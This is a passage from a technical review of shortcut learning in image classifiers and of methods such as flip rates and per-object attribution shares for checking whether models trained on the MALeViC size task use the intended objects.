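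Stammer and colleagues then tried to correct the network by training it so that its Grad-CAM maps highlighted the objects that define the class. The maps improved, but test accuracy rose only to 70.8%. Grad-CAM maps show where a network focuses, so they cannot show whether it uses the colour of the right cube or its shape and size.

A second model listed the shape, size, colour and material of each object, then classified the scene from the list. It scored 81.7% on the test images, and 91.3% after Stammer and colleagues trained it to rely on the correct entries in the list. *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (2021) reports more than 98% for a system that received the class rules as logic programs, so the images contain enough information to apply the rules. However, that system did not have to learn the rules from images with misleading colours.

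The size task could include a cue of this kind if the program tied the largest object's colour to the label. A model might then rely on that object's size, as the rule requires, or on its colour, and a map highlighting the object would be consistent with both. Changing the object's colour but not its size would distinguish between these explanations.

### Pairings swapped at test

Some benchmarks pair each class with a conflicting cue at test instead of making the cue random. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) contains about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds, all made with an image generator. In the one-to-one version, each breed appears against its own background in 97% of the pictures in one part of the training data and 87% in the other. The remaining pictures show all four breeds against one shared background. The change from 97% to 87% gives training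 methods some evidence that the link is unreliable. At test, each breed appears against a different background, usually one that was paired with another breed in training.

These percentages differ slightly from p in the size example, because a model that used only the background could still get the breed right by chance in a quarter of the shared-background pictures. It would therefore score 97.75% in the first part of the training data.

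With standard training, a small network scored 98–99% on pictures with the training pairings, but 72%, 70% and 66% with the new pairings on the easy, medium and hard versions. The three versions use the same percentages in training and differ only in the choice of backgrounds. Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how well a standard classifier did and offer no theory of why some pairings are harder.

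A benchmark score depends on the details of training as well as the strength of the cue. For ResNet50, a larger network, Lynch and colleagues report 77.5% on the easy one-to-one version after standard training, whereas Roder and Schweighofer report 93.3% for the same type of network.

Roder and Schweighofer's dataset, Spurious Vehicles, uses Spawrious's many-to-many design, in which groups of classes share groups of backgrounds. It has four classes (sedan, minivan, SUV and pickup truck) and four settings (urban, highway, rural and off-road), with 256 generated images for each of the 16 combinations. In training, two classes appear equally often in the same two settings, and the other two classes appear in the remaining settings. In testing, the two pairs of classes swap settings.

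Two classes share each setting in this design, so a model cannot identify a vehicle from the setting alone. But it can use the setting to narrow the choice to two classes and then use the vehicle to choose between them. This strategy could score 100% in training and would always fail after the swap. A network with standard training scored 37.9% on the swapped images and 9.5% on the worst combination of class and setting, though the second figure varied widely over three runs. When Roder and Schweighofer pasted the vehicles onto other backgrounds during training, accuracy on the same test images rose to between 95% and 96%, which shows that the vehicles are easy enough to recognise.

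Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared several such benchmarks in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* and found that methods that work on one can fail on another. In Roder and Schweighofer's results, retraining only a network's last layer, on data that balances the combinations of class and background, raised accuracy on the worst Waterbirds combination from 74.9% to 90.7%. On Spurious Vehicles, the same method reached 9.2%, no better than standard training. The method can use the birds that appear on the wrong background in the Waterbirds training set, but the Spurious Vehicles training set has no such exceptions.

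## Accuracy tests that expose shortcuts

A model's answers alone can expose a shortcut if the test includes scenes where the shortcut and the rule lead to different answers. Pezzelle and Fernández built several such tests for MALeViC. These tests rule out some shortcuts but not others. Ruling out the rest requires the more direct method of editing a scene and comparing the model's answers before and after.

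### Scores on the ordinary tests

Pezzelle and Fernández trained three models on MALeViC's true-or-false sentences. All three start from the same image features, taken from a network trained on photographs, but they use the sentence differently. CNN+LSTM, the simplest, joins the image features to an encoding of the sentence and passes both to a small classifier. Stacked attention uses the sentence to weight the regions of the image, in two rounds. FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation) uses the sentence to rescale the image features at four successive stages. FiLM had already scored close to 100% on CLEVR, where "big" is a fixed size.

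For each model and task, the table gives the average test accuracy of the best of 16 training configurations, each run three times. It also gives the ceiling accuracy, which is the best score that the rule with k = 0.29 can reach on the noisy labels. The last two rows show results on harder test sets for the models trained on POS and SET+POS.

| Test set | CNN+LSTM | Stacked attention | FiLM | Ceiling |
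|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUP1 | 81% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| POS1 | 55% | 93% | 85% | 97% |
| POS | 55% | 94% | 93% | 97% |
| SET+POS | 55% | 78% | 88% | 97% |
| POS-hard | 53% | 87% | 87% | 92% |
| SET+POS-hard | 46% | 48% | 65% | not reported |

These 2019 results come from model designs that are now old. CNN+LSTM could often tell whether an object was the biggest or smallest, but it did little better than guessing when the task involved a threshold. The other two models came within three or four points of the ceiling on POS. FiLM's 85% on POS1 is an average over runs that differed widely, and Pezzelle and Fernández suspect that in some of those runs the model learned a separate strategy for each shape.

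On SET+POS, the model should compare the target only with objects of its own shape. A model that ignored shape and applied the threshold to the whole scene would score about 65%, so neither stacked attention nor FiLM can have relied on that strategy alone. A model could do better, still without computing a threshold, by finding the objects of the target's shape and calling the target "big" if it is the largest and "small" if it is the smallest. Pezzelle and Fernández calculate that this max/min rule would score 92%, which is above both models' averages and level with FiLM's best run. The rule works well because there are often few objects of the target's shape. If there are only three, two of them are the largest and the smallest.

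### Removing the largest and smallest targets

The two hard test sets each contain 2,000 image-sentence pairs and leave out targets for which the max/min rule works. In POS-hard, the target is never the largest or smallest object in the scene. In SET+POS-hard, it is never the largest or smallest of its shape. The max/min rule scores 50% on both.

Stacked attention and FiLM each still scored 87% on POS-hard, where targets are in the middle of the size range, so they cannot have been treating "big" as "biggest". The highest achievable accuracy is also lower on this test, at 92%, because such targets tend to be closer to the threshold. Pezzelle and Fernández conclude that both models learned to compute the threshold over the whole scene.

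However, the target's own area is still a cue in POS-hard. If the areas are independent and k varies as it does in MALeViC, a model that calls the target big when its area is 90 or more would score about 82% on POS-hard in five-object scenes and 89% in nine-object scenes. The two models scored 87%, which lies between these figures, so they could have used the target alone.

The ordinary POS test gives better evidence of comparison. Under the same assumptions, a model that combined both shortcuts, using the max/min rule where it applies and the cut-off at 90 elsewhere, would score about 90% or 91%. Stacked attention and FiLM reached 94% and 93%. The margin is narrow but larger than the variation between their runs (a standard deviation of 0.2 points).

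The stacked attention model's accuracy fell from 78% on the ordinary test to 48% on SET+POS-hard. A model that applied the threshold to the right objects would score a little above 90% on SET+POS-hard, so this model was not using the intended rule and must have relied on shortcuts to reach 78%. Pezzelle and Fernández could not say exactly which shortcuts it used, but they found that it was biased towards treating targets as small, which it did in 73% of cases although half the targets were big.

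FiLM's accuracy fell 23 points to 65% without the easy targets, so much of its earlier success depended on them. It still did better than chance, but that doesn't show that it compared the target with other objects of its shape, because a classifier using only the cut-off at 90 would score about 75% when the target's shape has three objects, and more when it has four or five.

### Errors near the threshold

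Pezzelle and Fernández view FiLM more favourably because of the kind of errors it made. In its best run on SET+POS-hard, which reached 73% accuracy, most errors involved targets close to the threshold. Of the errors closest to the threshold, 83% were on big targets, which lie nearer to it than small ones do. A model that applied the rule but measured areas slightly wrongly would make the same kind of error.

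A later model shows a similar pattern. *Probing Cross-Modal Representations in Multi-Step Relational Reasoning* (Parfenova, Elliott and colleagues, 2021) tested LXMERT, a pretrained image-and-text model, on sentences about sets of three MALeViC scenes. In 76% of LXMERT's 224 errors, at least one of the three targets was within 0.1 of its threshold on a normalised scale. All three were at least 0.2 away in only 3% of errors. Part of this may reflect the task's design, since at least one of three targets will often be near its threshold even when the model answers correctly.

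A model that compares only the target's area with a fixed cut-off would also make errors more often near the threshold. In a scene with objects of area 30, 50, 80 and 90 and a threshold of 72.6, a target of area 80 is big, but a model with a cut-off of 90 would call it small. Such a model is wrong only when the target's area lies between the scene's threshold and the cut-off, which is more likely when the target is close to the threshold. The error pattern is therefore consistent with both the size rule and the target-only shortcut.

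Scenes that hold the target's area constant can test whether a model looks only at the target. Parfenova and colleagues found 15 test cases in which the target had the same area in all three scenes but not the same label. LXMERT answered 14 correctly. The sample is tiny, but a model that looked only at the target could not have told the scenes apart.

### What a score far below chance reveals

In another of the 2019 tests, Pezzelle and Fernández found a shortcut in the sentences. They retrained the models on half of the SET+POS data, choosing sentences that only called circles and rectangles "big" and squares and triangles "small". Half of the sentences were still false, so the models had to use the picture. They then tested the models on the reversed pairings, such as small circles and big squares. FiLM scored 85% on the pairings it had seen in training and 15% on the new ones. Stacked attention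 fell from 78% to 24%, and CNN+LSTM from 61% to 40%.

A score this far below 50% on 1,000 items practically rules out guessing, as it does when a colour cue is reversed at test, because a model needs information about the correct answer to be wrong so consistently. Reversing all of FiLM's answers would give 85%, so the model was still judging size as well as before. It had learned to answer "true" whenever a circle was big, because every training sentence about a circle used the word "big". It still answered this way when a sentence called the circle small, which was now wrong.

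In their follow-up, Pezzelle and Fernández confirmed this by deleting the adjective, which left sentences such as "The white rectangle is a rectangle". FiLM's scores stayed at 85% and 15%. When they instead swapped the adjective and kept the same picture, the model almost never changed its answer, although the correct answer changed every time.

Adding exceptions to the training data weakened the shortcut. Accuracy on the new pairings rose from 15% to 27% when 64 of the 8,000 training examples (0.8%) had reversed pairings, to 65% when 6.4% did, and to 75% when half did. But what the model learned about one shape did not carry over to others. When Pezzelle and Fernández trained it with both adjectives for triangles and circles but only one each for squares and rectangles, it scored 22% on "big square" and 23% on "small rectangle", the two pairings missing from training.

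An accuracy test designed to detect one shortcut can miss others. No change to the scenes in the hard test sets would have exposed this problem, because both adjectives appeared with every shape during the original training.

A wrong answer in a true-or-false task can only be the opposite answer, so a very low score is enough to show a reversal. With more classes, the tester also has to count which wrong answers the model gives. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, trained a small network to recognise four shapes, with textures that usually matched the shape. It scored 89% on test images where texture and shape matched and 6% where they conflicted, against 25% for chance. On the conflicting images, it chose the class that went with the texture 88% of the time. A network of the same type that first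 trained on random textures scored 88% on matching images and 81% on conflicting ones. The two networks therefore scored almost the same on matching images, although one relied on texture and the other mostly did not.

### Two measures based on editing scenes

Swapping an adjective while keeping the picture the same is an intervention, because it changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed two similar types of test for language models. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output. For example, replacing one place name with another in a tweet should not change whether a model classifies the tweet as positive or negative, but it changed the output of Google's commercial service in 20.8% of cases. A directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect. For example, adding an insult should not make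 the model rate the tweet as more positive. Neither type requires knowing the correct label of the original tweet.

Both types can be adapted to scenes with a known label rule. MALeViC does not include them. The two measures defined here are proposals for any dataset of such scenes. Let f(x) be the model's answer for scene x.

- The false-flip rate is the share of scenes for which f(x′) ≠ f(x), where x′ is the same scene with only the irrelevant objects redrawn. It should be 0%.
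- The required-flip rate is the share of scenes for which f(x″) ≠ f(x), where x″ is the same scene with the largest or smallest object altered so that the label flips. It should be 100%.

In the earlier scene with object areas of 30, 50, 80 and 120, enlarging the second-smallest object from 50 to 70 is an edit of the first type, and shrinking the largest from 120 to 90 is an edit of the second type.

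The next table shows how several simple strategies would perform. It assumes that every edit leaves the target between the largest and smallest objects, as in the hard test sets, and that k is fixed. The colour strategy uses the colour of an irrelevant object, which is blue or green, and redrawing picks one of the two colours at random.

| What the model does | False-flip rate | Required-flip rate |
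|---|---|---|
| Applies the size rule | 0% | 100% |
| Looks only at the target | 0% | 0% |
| Calls the target big only if it is the largest | 0% | 0% |
| Follows the colour of an irrelevant object | 50% | 0% |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% |

A model that looks only at the target has a perfect false-flip rate, because nothing outside the target can affect its answer. The required-flip rate reveals the shortcut, because the model's answer stays the same when the label flips. This makes it right about exactly one scene in each pair, so its accuracy over these pairs is 50%, even if it scored 86% or 91% on ordinary scenes. The false-flip rate is still needed, because a model that reacts to any change in the picture can also change its answer when the label flips.

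Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019), in *Towards Causal VQA*, made a similar pair of measurements on photographs. They used a neural network to erase objects and asked three models the same question before and after. Erasing objects irrelevant to the question changed between 6.5% and 17.9% of answers. For counting questions, they erased one of the objects to be counted, so the correct answer fell by exactly one. All three models failed to lower their answer by one in more than 75% of cases. The most accurate model answered 70.3% of the original questions correctly and changed 7.9% of its answers after irrelevant edits, while another model answered 66.0% correctly and changed 6.5%.

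Erasing an object from a photograph can leave traces or remove something that matters. Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz showed three people a sample of edits meant to leave the answer unchanged, and in 91% of cases all three agreed that the original answer still held. A program that draws scenes avoids these problems because it can redraw the edited scene and calculate the new label.

Improving one measure can make the other worse. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied handwritten-digit classifiers trained to ignore small pixel changes. For 87% of test digits, one classifier was mathematically guaranteed to give the original label after any change within a set limit. But changes within that limit can turn one digit into another. When Tramèr and colleagues made such changes by hand, the classifier agreed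 with human readers only 12% of the time. In the size task, training a model to ignore every change outside the target would carry the same risk.

Tests of recent vision-language models, which answer questions about images, also need both measures. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared edits that change the correct answer with edits of the same size in irrelevant parts of the image. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 96% of the first kind and 2% of the second, GPT-5-mini after 81% and 40%, and Grok 4.3 after 76% and 25%. GPT-5-mini responded to more of the relevant edits than Grok 4.3, but some of this apparent advantage may be instability, because it also changed its answer after more of the irrelevant ones.

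Matching the size of the edits matters in the size task as well, because shrinking the largest object reduces the total coloured area of the picture, and a model might respond to that total instead. If the largest object shrinks by 30, an irrelevant object should shrink by 30 in the comparison scene. The edits should also move the threshold well past the target. Zhu and colleagues found that models more often repeated their old answer when the change was small, and in the size task a narrow margin would make small measurement errors look like failure to use the object at all.

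Neither rate measures whether the answers are correct. A model that always gave the wrong answer would have a false-flip rate of 0% and a required-flip rate of 100%, the same as a perfect model. FiLM almost always answered incorrectly on the unseen pairings of shape and adjective. Zhu and colleagues also report pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model answers both images correctly, which could also be used for a size benchmark.

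The required-flip rate is more informative when reported separately for edits to the largest and smallest objects. Suppose a model ignores the smallest object and classifies the target as big if its area is more than 80% of the largest object's. In the scene with areas of 30, 50, 80 and 120, the model's answer correctly changes from small to big when the 120 shrinks to 90. In a scene with areas of 30, 70, 80 and 90, raising the 30 to 70 should change the answer from big to small, but the model's answer stays big. A combined rate could hide this failure if most of the edits in a test altered the largest object.

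## Measuring how much attribution falls on each object

The flip rates compare a model's answers on two versions of a scene. An attribution method needs only one version, but it usually scores pixels, while the size rule is about objects. To check an attribution map against the rule, a researcher has to turn the pixel scores into one number per object and work out what those numbers would be for a model that follows the rule perfectly.

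### From pixels to objects

The first step is to get a mask for each object, which marks the pixels the object covers. The program that draws the scenes can save these masks. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, made masks for 10,000 CLEVR-style scenes by rendering each scene a second time with the lights off and every object in its own flat colour. Masks are more precise than the boxes researchers often draw around objects in photographs, because a box also includes some background. A circle fills 79% of the smallest box around it, and a triangle at most half.

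The next step is to reduce the map to one non-negative number per pixel. A colour image has three values per pixel, and many methods score each value separately, so the researcher must choose how to combine the scores. The simplest way is to add up their absolute values. Arras and colleagues found no agreed way to combine them, so they tried ten and used the one that gave the best results for each attribution method.

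The last step is to add up the scores inside each mask and divide by the total for the whole image:

attribution share = (sum of |score| over the object's pixels) / (sum of |score| over all pixels)

If the absolute scores in an attribution map add up to 200 and those on the target add up to 50, the target's attribution share is 25%. The shares of all the objects and the background add up to 100%. Arras and colleagues call this share relevance mass accuracy, and *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) uses a version with boxes, called the Energy Game.

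Absolute values stop positive and negative scores from cancelling out, but they don't show whether an object makes an answer more or less likely. *Robust Models* therefore also measures how much of the attribution inside a box is positive. In the size task, a map for the answer "big" should be positive on the target and negative on the largest object, because enlarging the target makes "big" more likely and enlarging the largest object makes it less likely.

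The researcher also has to decide which objects to count. Some of the questions that Arras and colleagues used involve several objects, such as all those that match another in size. Which objects are relevant to such a question can be defined in more than one way, so they made several masks for each question, from strict to generous. For layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the model's score backwards through the network, the average share of attribution inside the mask was 82% for the strictest mask, 91% when the mask included every object selected at any step of the question, and 96% when it included all objects in the scene.

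A size benchmark could similarly report how much attribution falls on the target alone, the three designated objects, the reference set, and every object. The difference between the second and third figures is the attribution on objects that the model must examine but whose exact sizes do not matter.

### Pointing and overlap

Simpler measures use only the highest scores in a map. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game, which finds the highest-scoring pixel and counts a hit if it lies on the right object. The result is the fraction of attempts that are hits. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so always pointing at the centre scored 69.5% on one collection of photographs and 27.7% on a more crowded one. MALeViC places its objects at random, which largely removes the advantage of pointing at the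 centre.

However, a single pixel can lie on only one object, and the size rule involves three. If a hit on any of the three counted, a map that highlighted only the largest object would score 100%, the same as a map that highlighted all three.

Other versions of the pointing game count more pixels. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) uses every point above a chosen threshold, because earlier researchers had found the original game too forgiving. Arras and colleagues take the K highest-scoring pixels, where K is the number of pixels in the mask, and report the fraction that fall inside it. A few extreme pixels affect this measure less than they affect the attribution share.

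A researcher could also rank whole objects by their average score per pixel. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) states that an input that doesn't affect the output should not rank above one that does. By that standard, the target, largest and smallest objects should rank in the top three. A random ranking would achieve this in 1 in 10 scenes with five objects and 1 in 84 scenes with nine.

Some models assign attention weights to rectangular regions proposed by an object detector instead of to pixels. The researcher can then compare the top-ranked region with the object's box. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that both boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A value above 0.5 commonly counts as a match. This threshold is harder to meet for small objects. If the region is the right size but 3 pixels too far to one side, the value is 0.5 for a square box 9 pixels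 wide and 0.82 for one 30 pixels wide.

### What a perfect rule-follower would show

Consider again the scene with areas of 30, 50, 80 (the target) and 120. Suppose that a model's score s is the amount by which the target exceeds the threshold at k = 0.29:

s = target − 0.71·Max − 0.29·Min = 80 − 85.2 − 8.7 = −13.9

The score is negative, so the model correctly answers "small". The contribution assigned to each object depends on the attribution method, even though the model is simple and its rule is known.

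The gradient of s with respect to an object's area is 1 for the target, −0.71 for the largest object, −0.29 for the smallest and 0 for the object of area 50. The absolute values add up to 2, so the target gets 50% of the attribution, the largest object 35.5% and the smallest 14.5%.

But an attribution map scores individual pixels, which changes the shares. If the model measures an object by counting its pixels, the gradient is 1 at each pixel of the target, −0.71 at each pixel of the largest object and −0.29 at each pixel of the smallest. Adding up the absolute values over each mask gives 80, 85.2 and 8.7, so the largest object now receives slightly more than the target. The shares also depend on how the scores are combined. Squaring the pixel scores before adding them, as some of the ten options do, lowers the smallest object's share from 5% to about 2%.

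Occlusion gives different results again. Deleting the largest object by painting it black makes the target the largest, which raises s by 28.4, from −13.9 to 14.5, and changes the answer to "big". Deleting the smallest object makes the 50 the smallest and lowers s by 5.8. Deleting the 50 leaves s unchanged. Deleting the target leaves the question without an answer, so this method cannot assign the target a value.

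The effect of deleting the largest or smallest object depends on the object next in size. The 28.4 is 0.71 times the difference between 120 and 80, and the 5.8 is 0.29 times the difference between 50 and 30. If the scene contained a second object of area 120, deleting either one would have no effect, and an occlusion map would miss both even though their area helps set the threshold. Ties also cause a problem for gradients, because enlarging one of the two objects raises Max but shrinking it does not lower Max. Ties for largest are common in MALeViC unless the designer excludes them.

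Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant objects even when the model follows the rule perfectly. Suppose the target is always visible and the other three objects appear one at a time. In half of the orders, the 50 appears before the 30 and is the smallest object until the 30 appears. In those orders, adding the 50 raises s by 8.7, so its average contribution across all orders is 4.35. The 30 averages 10.15 and the 120 averages −28.4.

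The table compares the resulting shares. The first row shows a map that spreads its score evenly over the pixels of the four objects and so gives no information about what the model uses.

| Method | Target (80) | Largest (120) | Smallest (30) | Irrelevant (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over object pixels | 29% | 43% | 11% | 18% |
| Gradient with respect to area | 50% | 35.5% | 14.5% | 0% |
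| Pixel gradients, added up | 46% | 49% | 5% | 0% |
| Deletion | none | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Shapley values | none | 66% | 24% | 10% |

The irrelevant object's share can be much larger under Shapley values. In a scene with objects of area 70, 80 (the target), 110 and 120, the irrelevant object, with area 110, receives 34% and the smallest object receives 9%. A classifier that follows the rule perfectly would therefore fail a test that requires the designated objects to rank highest. A benchmark should calculate the expected values for each scene and each method rather than assume that an irrelevant object's share should be zero.

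Methods that keep only positive contributions, such as Grad-CAM, could leave out objects that the model uses. In the first scene the model answers "small", and a map of that answer explains −s. The largest and smallest objects contribute positively to −s and the target contributes negatively, so the map could leave out the target. For the answer "big", the map could show the target and leave out the other two.

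### Correcting for area

The even spread in the first row puts 82% of its score on the three designated objects, mostly because the largest one covers so many pixels. A benchmark that reported only the designated share would make this uninformative map look good. This share also depends on the number of objects. If the areas are independent and the target is neither the largest nor the smallest object, the designated three cover on average about 60% of the object pixels in five-object scenes and 33% in nine-object scenes. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) notes that in photographs, too, a high-scoring pixel is more likely to fall inside a larger mask by chance.

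A simple correction divides an object's attribution share by its area share, the fraction of the pixels it covers. A ratio of 1 means that the object receives as much attribution as expected from its size alone. Both shares must refer to the same set of pixels. If that set includes the background, every object can have a ratio above 1 just because the map assigns little attribution to the black areas. Leaving the background out of both shares is a better way to test whether a map distinguishes between objects.

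For the model that counts pixels, the ratios are 1.61 for the target, 1.14 for the largest object, 0.47 for the smallest and 0 for the irrelevant one. The first three are in the proportions 1 to 0.71 to 0.29, so the correction recovers the weights in the rule. The ratio for irrelevant objects is worth reporting separately because it changes more between an even map and a perfect one. It falls from 1 to 0, while the combined ratio for the designated objects rises only from 1 to 1.22.

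Corrections for area go back at least to *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), which measures how much a classifier uses context by dividing the average score per pixel outside an object's box by the average inside it. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) divides the attention on each object by the area of its mask. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) uses the ratio between total attention on a target and total attention on its surroundings without correcting for area, but looks only at how this ratio varies between experimental conditions.

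The size task allows an especially clean comparison between conditions because an object's role can change while its area stays the same. For example, an object of area 90 is the largest in a scene where no other object exceeds 80, but it becomes irrelevant if the researcher enlarges another non-target object to 120. A fall in its ratio would then reflect its new role and not its size.

Dividing by area assumes that an uninformative map would cover each object's surface evenly. But many networks respond strongly to edges, and the length of a square's outline grows with the square root of its area. If the four objects were squares and a map spread its score evenly along their outlines, the ratio would be 1.58 for the smallest and 0.79 for the largest, so dividing by area would make the model appear to favour the smallest object.

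Zhang and colleagues used a more flexible correction when they matched phrases to regions of photographs. They divided the total score in a region by its area raised to a power between 0 and 1, and for each method chose the power that located objects most accurately. This was most often 0.5, which matches how an outline's length grows with the square root of the area. A benchmark that tuned the power this way could hide the differences it was meant to measure.

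Researchers can check an attribution measure by applying it to artificial maps before using it on a model. *CREG* (2026) does this for attribution in vision-language models that judge the direction from one object to another. To check whether its measures simply favoured maps that highlight the target, it scored four kinds of artificial map on 500 random arrangements of two objects. The maps highlighted the target's centre, the target's whole box, both objects, or the line between them. Maps did not have to highlight only the target to score well. For the size task, useful artificial maps would include ones that spread attribution evenly, and ones that highlight only outlines, only the target, or the three designated objects.

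### Small objects on coarse maps

A coarse attribution map can be centred on the right place and still give a small object a low share of the score. If a 7 by 7 grid covers an image 224 pixels wide, each cell is 32 pixels wide. A square object 16 pixels wide that lies inside one cell covers a quarter of that cell, so if the cell's score is spread evenly, three-quarters of the score falls on the background. A square object 64 pixels wide that lines up with the grid fills its cells and loses none of their score. Smoothing the map during enlargement spreads the score further.

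*Region-CAM* (2025) describes how class activation maps highlight too much background around small objects and cover large ones incompletely. In *MalariAI* (2026), a classifier identifies the stage of malaria parasites from 64-by-64-pixel pictures of single cells. At the classifier's last layer, which has only a 2-by-2 grid, the share of a Grad-CAM-type map that fell inside the parasite's box was no higher than the box's share of the picture. At an earlier layer with a 4-by-4 grid, the share exceeded this baseline by 3 to 8 percentage points, depending on the parasite's stage. Resolution alone does not explain the improvement, because a neighbouring layer with the same grid did not improve comparably.

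The share of attribution on the target also rose with object size in the CLEVR-style scenes. When Arras and colleagues kept only questions about objects of at least 1,000 pixels, the average share rose from 9% to 29% for Grad-CAM and from 49% to 82% for plain gradients. They interpret such increases as a sign of easier questions, but a larger mask also covers more of a diffuse map by chance. Coarse maps cannot explain all of the increase, because it also occurred with plain gradients, which give every pixel a score.

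This problem particularly affects the size task because one of the designated objects is the smallest in the scene. A low attribution share for that object could reflect its low weight in the rule, its small area, the coarseness of the map, or a model that ignores it. Some researchers add a margin around each object to allow for coarse maps. Zhang and colleagues used 15 pixels because some of their maps were only 7 pixels across before enlargement. A margin of that size gives a 10-pixel square 16 times its original area but a 60-pixel square only 2.25 times, so the area share has to be calculated with the margin included.

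### FiLM's activation pictures

Pezzelle and Fernández briefly examined which parts of MALeViC scenes FiLM used. They randomly chose two borderline scenes from SET+POS-hard, both paired with the true sentence "The red rectangle is a big rectangle". FiLM's best run classified one correctly and the other incorrectly. FiLM keeps only the highest value of each image feature before classifying a scene, and their pictures show which locations supplied those values.

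Many of the values came from the red rectangle and the other rectangles, with a bias towards larger objects. Some also came from unrelated objects, especially in the scene that FiLM got wrong. Pezzelle and Fernández take this as a hint that FiLM uses features of several objects, but say that "no conclusions can be drawn" from the two examples.

Even with more examples, such pictures would be hard to interpret. Large objects cover more locations, so some bias towards them is likely whatever the model computes. Activity on a circle could mean that FiLM wrongly included the circle in the comparison, or only that FiLM recognised it as a shape to exclude. The pictures also show which features reached the classifier, but not how much each affected the answer.

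### LXMERT's attention heads

Parfenova and colleagues directly tested whether a model trained on MALeViC focuses on the target, largest and smallest objects. They used LXMERT, a transformer from 2019. Further training raised its accuracy on POS1 from 50% to 93.4%, where the ceiling is 97%. On the sets of three scenes mentioned earlier, where each sentence states how many of the three targets are big or small, accuracy averaged 88.6% over five runs, and the best run reached 88.8%.

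LXMERT receives each image as 36 rectangular regions from an object detector. Each of the 12 attention heads in its last layer assigns its own weights to the regions. The model uses a summary to classify the statement as true or false, and Parfenova and colleagues examined the weights that feed this summary. For each head, they took the region with the highest weight and checked whether its overlap with the box of the target, the largest or the smallest object was above 0.5. They compared the results with those for a randomly chosen region.

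Many heads focused on the target. Head 9 often selected the smallest object, never the largest, and the target less often than chance. Head 11 was the only one that reliably selected the largest. One might hope to see this pattern in a model that computes the threshold from Max and Min.

The evidence is weak partly because Parfenova and colleagues analysed only the best run and only its correct answers, so the results cannot show whether attention went elsewhere when the model made mistakes. They also dropped regions that the detector had labelled as black or dark background, so a head that attended mostly to the background would count as focusing on the object that received the most attention after it. The random baseline appears to have drawn from all 36 regions, including the background, which would make it easier to beat.

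Head 9's role is also less clear than the overall figures suggest. In the sample scene that Parfenova and colleagues show, it attends to every object except the largest ones, but this does not necessarily mean that it identifies the smallest. The target in POS1 can also be the largest or smallest object, so the three sets of results overlap.

Attention weights do not measure how much a region affects the output. A high weight means that the model draws heavily on a region in one layer, but later computation may not use that information. Earlier layers can also spread information about an object to other regions. Parfenova and colleagues did not test whether switching off heads or changing objects would change the answers.

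They looked for the threshold itself inside the model using a probe, a simple separate model trained to predict a quantity from a network's internal values. A linear probe predicted the thresholds of the 6,000 test images with a mean squared error of 0.0000664, so the typical error is about 0.008 on a scale where a square filling the whole image equals 1.

This accuracy shows that the model contains information about the threshold, but it might have encoded something simpler, such as the largest object's size. When the areas are independent, that size alone accounts for nearly 90% of the variation in the threshold, because the formula gives it so much weight. A prediction from the largest object's size alone would therefore be a useful baseline, but Parfenova and colleagues give no baseline for this probe, although they do for another. A stronger test would use scenes with the same largest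 object and different smallest objects, and check that the predicted threshold still follows the formula. Even then, the probe would show only that the model contains the information, not that its answers depend on it.

### SHAP values in a plain image classifier

Cinà and colleagues applied attribution to MALeViC scenes in 2023, and theirs appears to be the only later study to do so. They trained a small network to judge the red object's size, computed a SHAP value for every pixel, and divided the sum of the absolute values inside an object's box by the sum for the whole image. This is the attribution share computed with boxes instead of masks, which makes little difference for squares and rectangles.

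They then tested specific expectations, such as that at least 10% of the attribution falls on the target when the answer is correct. For each expectation, they picked an image that met it and compared its attribution share with the shares in the other images. The shares typically differed by about 6 percentage points, even when the chosen image had less than 5% of its attribution on the target, so the target's share was low throughout. The target, largest and smallest objects together tended to receive less than half of the attribution.

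Cinà and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that these "prove" that the network relies on spurious correlations. If attribution were spread evenly over the objects, the designated three would receive about 33% to 60% of it, depending on the number of objects, and less if some fell on the background. Without an area correction, "less than half" could be more or less than an even spread would give. The Shapley values above also show that irrelevant objects can receive a substantial share even when a model follows the rule perfectly, although those values are for whole objects, not single pixels.

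In a second experiment, Cinà and colleagues trained a network of the same design to detect vehicles in photographs. Much of its attribution fell on the objects, as they had hoped. But vehicles and animals often fill a large part of a photograph, whereas each MALeViC shape covers only a small part of its image. This difference in area may partly explain the contrast between the two networks.

The low share on the target is also puzzling because the network's 91.5% accuracy is close to what a model could achieve from the target's area alone, and such a model should have nearly all its attribution on the target. If the SHAP maps are faithful, they are evidence against this shortcut as well as the size rule, and suggest that the network also uses something else in the image. If the maps are merely diffuse, they reveal little about what it uses. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that their method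 depends on the explanations being faithful to some degree. Resizing or removing objects would have tested the network's reliance on them without a map, but they did not do this.

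## Finding out which objects a trained model uses

When the target gets a low attribution share, as in the experiment by Cinà and colleagues, the network may not be using the target, or the attribution map may be wrong. Many researchers avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the network has learned the intended rule. They reason that the network must be using the designated objects because its accuracy is high and the rest of the image carries no information about the label. Domeniconi and colleagues, whose networks reached about 99% accuracy, rely on this argument when they treat the pixels of each geometric figure as the correct map.

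### What high accuracy proves

Part of the argument is sound. Suppose a program redraws only the irrelevant parts of a test image. The label stays the same, so if the network's answer changes, at least one of the two answers is wrong. If the labels contain no noise and the redrawn images follow the same distribution as the test images, a network with accuracy a satisfies:

false-flip rate ≤ 2(1 − a)

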